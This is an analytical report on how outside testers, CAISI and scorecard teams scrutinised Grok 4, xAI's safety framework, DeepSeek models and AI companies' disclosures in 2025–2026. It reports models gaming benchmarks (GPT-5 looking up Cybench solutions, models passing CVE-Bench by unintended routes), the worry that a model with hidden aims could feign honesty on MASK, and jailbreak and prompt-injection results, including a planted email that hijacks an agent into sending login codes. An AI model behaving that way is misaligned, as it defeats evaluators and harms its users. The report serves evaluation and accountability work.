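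This is good evidence that Grok 4 would answer some requests of these kinds, but it comes from one person's testing over two days. The tester reported no success rates, made no side-by-side comparison with rival models and did not mention any expert check on whether the answers would have worked. The tester thought the nuclear answer was of little use to anybody without weapons-grade material, and noted that Grok 3 had sometimes given similar answers on other subjects. The tester also wrote that nothing would reasonably stop Grok from helping with advanced biological weapons, but had not examined them.

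SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), a second outside test published on 14 July, found that Grok 4 failed most safety tests when it ran without added protection. SplxAI sells that protection, so its finding offers only limited support.

On 15 July the LessWrong tester noted that xAI had added simple filters that seemed to look for keywords in chemical, biological and self-harm queries. The filters did not stop any of the approaches in the post. The next day the tester spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff and gave them more details, but saw no further changes. xAI therefore talked to at least one outside critic that week, though it did not answer Fortune's questions.

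Some readers of the post doubted that this mattered much. One commenter argued that people were confusing extinction risk with "brand safety". The commenter said that whether AI could one day kill everyone depends on how capable it becomes, and that training a model to refuse ugly requests does almost nothing about that, so xAI had only skipped some "safety theater". Another commenter replied that a company that neglects simple precautions has shown what kind of company it is. The tester was more worried that someone in crisis would ask Grok about suicide and get instructions.

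The commenter was right that a refusal rate is a poor measure of extinction risk. But the argument stopped working as a defence of xAI in August, when the company took the opposite position and presented its safeguards as the reason Grok 4 was safe to release. A later comment in the same thread pointed out that if those safeguards did not work, xAI had failed at something basic that it was trying to do.

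### The model card of 20 August

xAI published the card together with the final framework. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company assembled thousands of queries in six languages, all showing a clear intent to commit a crime, and used another AI model to judge Grok's replies. Grok answered almost none of them. The rate rounded to 0%, and to at most 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. Grok did worse on AgentHarm, a public test in which a model can use tools to carry out harmful tasks, where it complied with 14%. Agent hijacking succeeded in 2% of attempts on another public test.

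xAI also removed the safeguards and measured what Grok could do without them. It had named the same tests in its February draft, with example limits.

| Test | What it measures | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 (API) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | 15% | 60% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | 47% | 38.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology | 65% | 87% | not given |
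| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge of hacking | 50% | 79% | not given |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | not given |

Grok 4 exceeded every example limit in the draft. This broke no rule, because xAI had never adopted the limits, and the draft did not specify whether they applied with safeguards on or off. The comparison with experts is also inexact, because xAI used only the text questions from VCT, while the virologists' score comes from a version with images. Still, xAI called Grok 4's biology skills expert-level and named them as its area of highest concern.

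In the final framework, xAI (2025) replaced its limits on capability with two others. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal test that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It must also lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. Grok 4 lied on 43%, within the limit, but a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied on 71.9%. Grok 4's model card gives no result for the SecureBio test, and its refusal figures come from a different set of queries, so readers could not tell whether Grok 4 had met the limit that mattered most for biological and chemical weapons.

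Grok 4's biology scores were too high for xAI to argue that the model knew too little to be dangerous, so the company relied on safeguards. xAI reported that it had instructed the model in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests and had added filters to all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, it relied on refusals alone because, it said, Grok was still much weaker than a human professional.

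### What outside readers found missing

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, published the fullest critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, in early September. His main objection to the card was that xAI relied on safeguards to make Grok safe but reported no red-teaming of them. A low answer rate on a fixed list of queries shows that the model resists most of the attacks on the list, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one jailbreak that works every time. xAI had promised red-teaming in February, but the part of the final framework on safeguards omits that promise.

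Stein-Perlman also reported that in the week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent. xAI had blocked the request by the time he published. He suggested that the company's test queries might be unrealistic, perhaps including only those that openly stated a wish to do harm. The card's description of the queries fits this suggestion, which could explain how Grok scored 0% and still answered him. It does not explain why the filters missed the request, because xAI's list of restricted steps includes producing the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Another possible explanation is an exception for information that anyone can easily find online, which xAI (2025) added to a second draft on 20 February and kept. One request in some quick testing can't show how often the filters failed, but it does show that they did not reliably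 block even a direct question.

xAI also changed the card after publishing it. In the first version, xAI stated that Grok 4's hacking abilities fell short of a professional's and credited UK AISI with the testing behind that conclusion. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI removed the institute's name on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or updating the card's date. It kept the conclusion but attributed it only to "third-party testing". Stein-Perlman found this somewhat suspicious but did not know the reason. If the first version was accurate, xAI was already cooperating with a government tester that summer.

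xAI's safeguards also depended on keeping Grok 4's weights secret. xAI stated in the framework that its security could stop a motivated attacker who lacked a government's backing. Stein-Perlman found that implausible and noted that xAI offered no evidence for it, though it could have let an outside auditor check and report publicly. On the same day, he pointed out, news broke that xAI had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok.

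But he agreed with the commenter on LessWrong that misuse was a fairly small problem. His harshest criticism was of xAI's plan for keeping control of future models, which relied heavily on the MASK limit. A model with hidden aims could behave honestly during a test to get released, and MASK would not detect it. He argued that a limit of 50% was far too high even as a measure of honesty. When AI Lab Watch reposted the critique a week later, he wrote that xAI had not replied.

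The card also does not cover the model that people were using in July. xAI tested the versions that were on sale on 20 August, after it had added safeguards, and gave no dates for its capability tests, so the card does not show whether Hendrycks was right about testing before the launch. xAI attributed a willingness to help with serious crime to "previous generations of Grok", although the LessWrong tester had found it in Grok 4.

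### Whether the critics caused the changes

The July filters do only moderately well on the five checks. They appeared within five days of the LessWrong tests and covered three of the tester's subjects, but not drugs or propaganda. xAI gave no public reason for them. The tester tried them and confirmed that they existed, but found that they did not solve the problem. The conversation with xAI's safety staff cannot have prompted them, because it took place a day after the tester noted them. The LessWrong post may have prompted them, but other possible causes include the uproar over the antisemitic posts and similar discoveries by other users. The tester later wrote that xAI had always meant to catch such answers with filters, but that the filters had worked badly. Public pressure probably made xAI act sooner, but the evidence doesn't show that this particular report did.

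xAI blocked the nerve-agent request before Stein-Perlman published his critique, so the critique cannot have caused that change. Around the same time, in late August, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt. It later published them on GitHub, where outsiders could at least read them.

The card passes more of the checks. xAI published it after weeks of criticism for not having one, and it contained the kinds of results Barak and Marks had asked for. But xAI presented it as part of a general commitment to transparency and did not mention the critics. Nobody outside the company is known to have repeated its measurements, and Stein-Perlman's one observation counts against them. There are also other explanations for the timing. The framework had been overdue since May under xAI's own promise. xAI also specified in the card that its results covered the versions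 available in the EU, where the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August. xAI might well have published something that month even if Barak and Marks had never posted.

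## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek, September 2025

xAI's model card was a company's account of its own product. Six weeks later, on 30 September 2025, CAISI published an account of three DeepSeek models in which DeepSeek had no known part. It was the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones, cost more to use and were far easier to turn against the people using them.

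### The order to test Chinese models

The instruction came from America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025. In the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration told CAISI to study leading Chinese models and, "as appropriate", to publish evaluations of them. The instruction was part of a passage on free speech and covered only whether the models censor their answers or repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

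CAISI's wider tests fell under a broader remit. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, restructured the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI. A hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026) lists the tasks he gave it, which include testing AI for national security risks, leading evaluations of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and making voluntary agreements with AI companies. NIST said in its announcement of the DeepSeek results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition and security weaknesses in adversaries' systems.

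CAISI was both the American AI industry's main contact in government and the official tester of that industry's foreign competitors. The American models in its comparison all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already giving it privileged access to their systems. This doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to examine how CAISI made them.

### Three DeepSeek models against four American ones

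CAISI tested R1, which had made DeepSeek famous in January; R1-0528, a May update; and V3.1, the most capable of the three. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Thirteen measured performance. Many were public, including tests of software repair, general knowledge and competition mathematics (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025). CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

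CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's API, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). It cannot have run GPT-5 or Opus 4 this way, because their weights are secret. It presumably used services controlled by OpenAI and Anthropic, which could have added filters. Some of the safety results may therefore compare a model without added filters to one with them. Separate results for gpt-oss would help show how much this mattered, but NIST pooled the American models' results in its announcement.

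NIST's announcement consists mostly of ratios and averages. Ticong's article and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* give more of the underlying rates from CAISI's 69-page report.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | V3.1: 40% | GPT-5: 74% |
| Software faults repaired (SWE-bench Verified) | V3.1: 55% | 63% to 67% |
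| Hijacked agents that tried to send out login codes | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Hijacked agents that wrote phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | leading model: none |
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Misleading party narratives echoed, in English | V3.1: 5% | 2% to 3% |
| Misleading party narratives echoed, in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2% to 3% |

CAISI's headline findings use DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1, for capability and its most secure model, R1-0528, for hijacking and jailbreaks. This favored DeepSeek, since no single model had the best scores in both areas. A customer who chose V3.1 for its coding would get weaker security than R1-0528's headline results.

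### Software repair and hacking

CAISI found the widest performance gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. That figure appears to be a relative difference. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real past faults in open-source software, the top American model scored 67% and V3.1 scored 55%, a gap of 12 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms. On Cybench, which uses challenges from hacking competitions, GPT-5 solved 85% more than V3.1. Daily Security Review gives the range as 20% to 80%, which roughly fits both results.

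GPT-5's Cybench score may be inflated by cheating. In each of Cybench's 40 challenges, a model must break into a piece of software or examine files to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". The challenges come from competitions, and many of the original competitors have posted their solutions online. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up the answer. It found none by R1 or R1-0528, and did not list V3.1 among the models it checked. If GPT-5 attempted each challenge once, and if these were the runs behind the September report, removing the three successes would lower its score from 74% to about 66%, still far above V3.1's.

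The same search produced evidence for and against private tests. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford's critique of the evaluation and the fullest one, objected that nobody could reproduce results from CAISI's secret benchmarks. Hartford makes AI models without the usual refusals, which he disclosed, and he has an obvious interest in open-weight models. CAISI's experience with Cybench is a good argument for secrecy, because a model can't look up a solution that nobody has published. But CAISI also found that Opus 4 and several other models had passed tasks on its private version of CVE-Bench, another hacking test, without exploiting the flaw each task was about. They had instead produced the required effect on the target server, such as making it stop responding, in some other way. Outsiders could not have caught this in CAISI's version. The developers of the public version had meanwhile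 closed several such loopholes, and CAISI said it would adopt their fixes.

Hartford's objection therefore has some force against results from private tests, but not against Cybench or SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can run on the same DeepSeek weights. UK AISI's separate measurements also support the finding on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

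DeepSeek did much better in other subjects. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security, noted in *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) that DeepSeek's models nearly matched the American ones in science and mathematics, and that its newer models far outperformed its older ones. Lutnick's statement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" fits the hacking results but not those in science and mathematics.

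CAISI's scores were also a check on developers' own claims. Daily Security Review reported that developers' published scores tended to be higher than CAISI's, particularly in software engineering. CAISI attributed this to chance and to differences in the software around the model and the amount of text it could generate, so such a gap does not show that a developer cheated.

### The cost of a finished task

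CAISI compared models by the cost of completing a task rather than by list price. DeepSeek's list prices were low, and it had a reputation for being cheap. But developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and models differ in how many tokens they need. A model that charges half as much per token as another but uses three times as many costs 50% more for the same job. CAISI found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for a similar level of performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. According to Ticong, this figure included retries and the use of outside tools.

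CAISI found that GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1. If V3.1 costs a dollar, GPT-5-mini costs 65 cents, so V3.1 is about 54% more expensive. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that V3.1 is 35% more expensive, which understates the difference.

Hartford said that CAISI had compared cost per token and had given no method. He seems to have been wrong on both points. CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks, and Daily Security Review reported that CAISI had explained why it paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and had acknowledged the limits of doing so.

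The evaluation is weaker in how NIST presented the cost result. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but it compared only one pair of models, and the American one, GPT-5-mini, is OpenAI's cheaper alternative to GPT-5. The comparison is also little help to a company that runs DeepSeek's weights itself, which pays for computers and electricity rather than by the token. Prices also change quickly. In May 2026, CAISI found that on five of seven benchmarks DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the American model it used for comparison.

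### One hijacking trial from start to finish

The hijacking result matters most to anyone building an AI agent, because the victim is the agent's own user. CAISI tested for hijacking with AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, explains how the framework works and how CAISI extended it.

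Each trial combines an ordinary task from the user with a hostile task the testers have planted. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, using a simulated mailbox and simulated tools for reading and sending messages. The testers have put an instruction in one of the emails to send a login code to an address the user doesn't know. The agent has to read that email to do its job, and the model receives the user's request and the email as parts of one long text. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material the agent is only supposed to read.

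The attack succeeds if the agent sends the code, even if the agent also writes an excellent summary; otherwise it fails. The testers repeat the trial with many combinations of user task and planted task, and divide the number of successful attacks by the number of trials.

R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of trials, compared with 4% for the American models, so it was about nine times as likely to be hijacked. V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of attempts, and the leading American model wrote none. The gap for phishing is larger, but it can't be expressed as a ratio because the American model's rate was zero.

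CAISI's headline figure, an average over tasks like these, is that agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. CAISI would get such a figure by dividing R1-0528's average rate by the American average. NIST announced the ratio without the two averages, so the announcement does not show how often the attacks succeeded. Rates of 48% and 4% would give a ratio of 12, but so would 12% and 1%. An attacker would take over a DeepSeek agent about half the time in the first case and about one time in eight in the second. The American average cannot have been above about 8%, because R1-0528's rate cannot have been above 100%.

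A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. In its January post, CAISI reported that repeating five planted tasks 25 times each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt on an American model had an independent 4% chance of working, at least one of 25 would succeed 64% of the time. An attacker would almost certainly succeed against a model with a 37% rate, so a ninefold gap would shrink to less than twofold. Attempts are not independent in practice, as the smaller increase CAISI measured shows, but repeated attempts would probably still narrow the gap.

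CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then designed attacks specifically for that model, and the best worked 81% of the time. CAISI concluded that testers need to adapt their attacks to each model. NIST did not state in its announcement whether CAISI did this for the DeepSeek comparison. If CAISI used the same well-known attacks on every model, American developers may have already trained their models to resist them, in which case the gap between American models and DeepSeek's would be smaller against an attacker who wrote new ones.

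Hartford also complained that NIST should have tested earlier American models for comparison, and these older figures partly provide that comparison. Less than a year before the DeepSeek report, CAISI had hijacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model, in 57% of single attempts on a set of tasks that included sending out a login code. The attacks may well have differed, so the figures don't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or R1 was more vulnerable, but they suggest that American developers had only recently reduced this weakness in their own models.

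American models are not immune to hijacking. CAISI later reported that attackers in a public contest had hijacked all 13 leading models at least once. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested later models against a different kind of attack, which works through the resources an agent uses, and found no American advantage. The attack succeeded 89.6% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84.1% with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. This doesn't contradict CAISI's 2025 result, but it is a reason not to treat "12 times" as a general measure of how safe American agents are.

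### Jailbreaks and the missing filters

CAISI tested the models with openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American models to 8%. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed help in 95% to 100% of tests and American models in 5% to 12%. The figures differ slightly, presumably because the two sources group the results differently, but both show a very large gap.

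CAISI tested the weights without the filters on DeepSeek's own app, so the result applies to the businesses and individuals who download the model, not to users of the app. Hartford agreed that such businesses should test any model they use and add their own filters.

He also argued that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with the wrong models, and that a comparison with Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral would have shown that open-weight models in general have fewer protections. CAISI did include one open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford mentioned only to call it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving test results. But Cisco's January test supports his broader point, since its program jailbroke Llama 3.1 almost as often as R1. CAISI showed that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than those of two American companies that put a lot of work into preventing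 it, but not that Chinese models in general are easier to jailbreak than American ones.

Hartford explained CAISI's finding by saying that DeepSeek had spent less on safety training. That is plausible, but it does not refute the finding.

Later DeepSeek models had mixed results in another group's tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (February 2026) found that jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's V3.2 only 9.6% of the time, less often than on one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They worked on V3.2-Speciale, a variant of the same model, 45.3% of the time. The attacks and requests differed from CAISI's, so the lower rates could reflect better safeguards or weaker attacks. The gap between the two variants is easier to interpret because both took the same test. It suggests that DeepSeek could make a model considerably more resistant to jailbreaks but did not do so for every model it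 released.

### Measuring party narratives

For the part of the evaluation that the Action Plan had specifically ordered, CAISI designed its own test of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, because no standard test existed. It listed narratives promoted by the Chinese Communist Party that it considered inaccurate or misleading, then counted how many each model echoed. CAISI (2025) used an expanded version of the test that December and described the score as the average share of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with.

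NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models. Still, V3.1 usually did not repeat them. It scored 12% in Chinese, four to six times the American figure, and 5% in English, about twice the American figure. These figures don't count cases where a model avoids a question without repeating anything false.

CAISI ran the weights itself, so it could establish that the bias was in the model and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website. A company that downloads the model to avoid Chinese servers therefore still gets biased answers.

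Other researchers had already found something similar. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, asked in English and two forms of written Chinese. R1's answers contained substantially more Chinese state propaganda and anti-American bias than o3-mini-high's, and the amount varied by language. Human annotators checked some of the scoring, but an OpenAI model did much of it, which is a weakness because OpenAI also made one of the two models being compared.

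The bias also seemed to be growing. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compared R1 with R1-0528 and found that the newer model more often gave short, evasive answers that read like official statements. CAISI rated R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so one kind of safety training improved as political control tightened, though nothing shows that one caused the other.

The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) reached a different conclusion. It reports getting R1 to call Xi a dictator and describe concentration camps in Xinjiang without any advanced jailbreak, and argues that this challenges the popular view of DeepSeek as a propaganda machine. This is compatible with CAISI's numbers, because a model that echoes a small share of party narratives by default can still contradict the party when someone works around its usual answers.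 CAISI measured the default answers, which are what most users see.

Hartford complained that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. He was right that the test could not have detected any, since it counted only Chinese government narratives and the US, a rival government, had decided which of them were misleading. This limits what anyone can conclude about the neutrality of American models, but it does not erase the difference between DeepSeek's models and the others on these questions.

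In November the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's models tended to write code with more flaws when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, especially persecuted minorities, according to FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). CAISI had not looked for this problem. FDD's title raises the possibility of intent, but the additional flaws could also be an accidental side effect of political training.

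### A thousand per cent more downloads

CAISI also tracked how widely people were using DeepSeek's models. Downloads from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to about 11 times their earlier level. Such a large increase was to be expected, because DeepSeek released R1 that month and was just becoming famous. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one company may download a model many times, or download it once and serve millions of people.

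Queries on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, are a better sign of actual use. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than a comparable American open-weight model received in its first month. NIST still listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged behind American models. DeepSeek could be behind overall while growing quickly, but NIST's announcement includes no total that would show how far behind it was.

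Hartford's main accusation was that NIST had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the weights on one's own computer, which does not. He wrote that by counting these downloads while warning of national security risks, NIST had misled people into thinking that the weights themselves might spy on them. He invited readers to run the model and watch their network traffic, and predicted that they would see no data leave.

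He was right about the weights, and NIST's announcement contains no claim of a back door or hidden surveillance. But his experiment would not detect the risks that CAISI measured. The attacker could be anyone, and a hijacked agent running on a private server with no link to China can still send out a login code through the email account its owner connected to it.

### "Adversary AI"

Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", declared that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He credited President Trump's Action Plan. CAISI was much more careful in the report. MeriTalk quoted its statement that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and its warning that the measurements had known methodological limitations. CAISI also called its findings preliminary.

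Hartford took Lutnick's language as proof that the evaluation was industrial policy disguised as security research, and that the government was attacking open science to protect American companies. Lutnick was certainly promoting American industry, but the Action Plan doesn't fit the second claim well. In it, the administration praised open-weight models because startups can use them without depending on one supplier and businesses can run them on sensitive data. It wanted the leading open-weight models to be American.

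Politics probably influenced the choice of what to measure more than the measurements themselves. The administration wanted a comparison between America and China, and CAISI compared two strong American developers with one Chinese developer. MeriTalk pointed out that the evaluation did not include xAI's Grok, which had been found to produce misinformation and hateful language. It also did not include Google, Meta, or Chinese developers other than DeepSeek, such as Alibaba. Lutnick used the results to draw a conclusion about the two countries, although they are good evidence only about the seven models tested.

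The models were also ageing. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in the same week as the report, and Tom's Hardware suggested that this might make some of the results moot. But age matters less for open-weight models than for an app, because people can keep using R1 and V3.1 as long as they have the files.

### What DeepSeek, Congress and buyers did

CAISI is not known to have asked DeepSeek for anything, such as documents, a version of the model without safeguards, or comments on a draft. NIST did not mention any contact with DeepSeek in its announcement. There is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek refused to take part. DeepSeek is not known to have replied to the findings.

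People in Washington were the most receptive to the report. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, told Axios he hoped it would increase bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a bill to keep DeepSeek's products off federal equipment. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but "on steroids".

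FDD argued that DeepSeek's rapid improvement showed that American controls on chip exports were too weak, and urged the Commerce Department to broaden them and hire more people to enforce them. Lutnick, who runs that department, had instead used the evaluation to emphasise how far behind DeepSeek was. There was evidence for both readings, since DeepSeek trailed badly in hacking but had nearly caught up in science.

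It is much harder to tell whether the report changed what anyone bought or used. No agency or company is known to have dropped DeepSeek because of it, and the download figures end when it was published. The effect on CAISI is clearer, because testing Chinese models became a regular activity there. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists evaluations of three more among CAISI's publications.

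There is also no good evidence that DeepSeek changed its models in response. After the report, *ForesightSafety Bench* found a low jailbreak rate for V3.2, which concerns the same kind of weakness. But it used a different test, and DeepSeek is not known to have cited CAISI's findings as a reason for any change. DeepSeek had its own commercial reasons to improve, and V3.2-Speciale was much easier to jailbreak, which does not suggest that the company was systematically fixing the problems CAISI found.

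Others could make the repairs without DeepSeek's help. Ticong reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University had produced their own version of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei said blocked nearly all common threats. Ticong described this as a separate development, so it can't be credited to CAISI. But it shows that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strengthen its safeguards as well as remove them.

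## Scorecards that grade companies which do not answer, 2025 and 2026

As far as anyone knows, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without asking the company for anything. Two teams that publish scorecards of AI companies did ask the companies for information. Researchers at Stanford and three other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, runs the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices. When companies did not answer, both teams scored them from public material. A low score can therefore result from poor practice or from not answering, and it takes some work to tell which.

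### Stanford's form and the companies that filled it in

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people are using it.

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies for a report covering every indicator. Seven sent one (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer), down from 14 a year earlier. The team compiled its own reports on six others that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, the French developer Mistral, and xAI. The remaining ten got no score, so a company could avoid a low score by not taking part, but only if the team was willing to leave it out. Apple, Microsoft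 and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, did not respond. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

To compile the six reports, team members searched company websites, code repositories, papers and regulatory filings, with a Chinese speaker reading the Chinese material. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude did the same search separately. For each company, the agent found information the team had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information the team had found on an average of eight. The team combined the results, but the number of misses suggests that some scores of zero may still mean only that nobody found the right document.

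Two people then scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The team sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and Anthropic and DeepSeek, which had not sent reports, responded at this stage. The team also thanks two people at xAI for their engagement but does not describe the contact. One of them is Dan Hendrycks, the adviser who had defended Grok 4's testing.

| Who compiled the report | Scores out of 100 | Average |
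|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54 |
| The index team | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25 |

The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba can be calculated from other numbers in the paper. The two companies average 29 and differ on 12 indicators, of which DeepSeek satisfied nine and Alibaba three. xAI's score of 14 is for Grok 3, so the Grok 4 model card of August 2025 did not count toward it.

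Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, but much of the difference comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. These three sell mainly to other businesses, which have more use for this kind of information than consumers do. The other companies that wrote reports average 36.5, and Anthropic scored higher than all of them without sending one.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Companies can include unpublished facts in their own reports, and companies that don't send reports may be more secretive in general. To separate the two, the team looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something to the public, such as a model's weights or a log of changes. Companies that sent reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators and the others averaged 3.5, about three quarters as much. On the whole index, the others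 scored less than half as much. With so few companies and indicators this is a rough test, but it suggests that the missing reports explain a good part of the gap and real secrecy explains some of the rest.

### A point for listing risks and none for measuring them

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the evidence for each point DeepSeek scored. The indicator "Risks taxonomy" requires a company to disclose the risks it considered when developing the model, and DeepSeek scored 1. The evidence included a DeepSeek web page listing false answers, privacy, copyright, bias and a few other risks, and a passage in the January R1 paper about training the model to be harmless. The report also quotes DeepSeek's terms of use at length, including rules against bullying, pornography and, in its user agreement, "subverting state power". None of this evidence shows that DeepSeek had measured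 any of these risks.

The next indicator, "Risks evaluation", requires a company to test its model before release for most of the risks it listed, and to publish numerical results at the time of release. DeepSeek scored 0, and the evidence entry reads "Not disclosed".

DeepSeek's score of zero follows the rule, because its safety results for R1 came eight months after the model, too late to count. But the explanation beside the score, that DeepSeek provided no information about risk evaluations, was out of date when the index appeared in December. DeepSeek had published the results in *Nature* in September, and the index team knew of the paper, since it used the supplement to score the size of DeepSeek's training data.

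Some of the other rules award points for disclosure alone. A company earns the point on outside testing before release if it discloses that nobody did any, and the point on protecting its weights from theft if it discloses that it takes no measures. These rules are sensible for an index of transparency, but a company could collect points by admitting that it had done nothing about safety.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

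The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge the safety practices of nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public documents, press reports, outside test results and a 35-question survey that they emailed to the companies in April. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores.

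xAI answered the survey in both 2025 editions. This follows from the institute's remark that in 2026 xAI failed to submit for the first time since the first edition, which came out in 2024. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, reported that five of the eight companies took part in the December 2025 edition, so xAI was one of the five. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

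| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | No |

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain. If the experts weighted everything equally, it would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points on a scale that tops out at 4.3. xAI scored 0.65, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. Answering might have raised its F to a D-, but this indicator alone can't account for a fall from a D, which requires at least 1.0.

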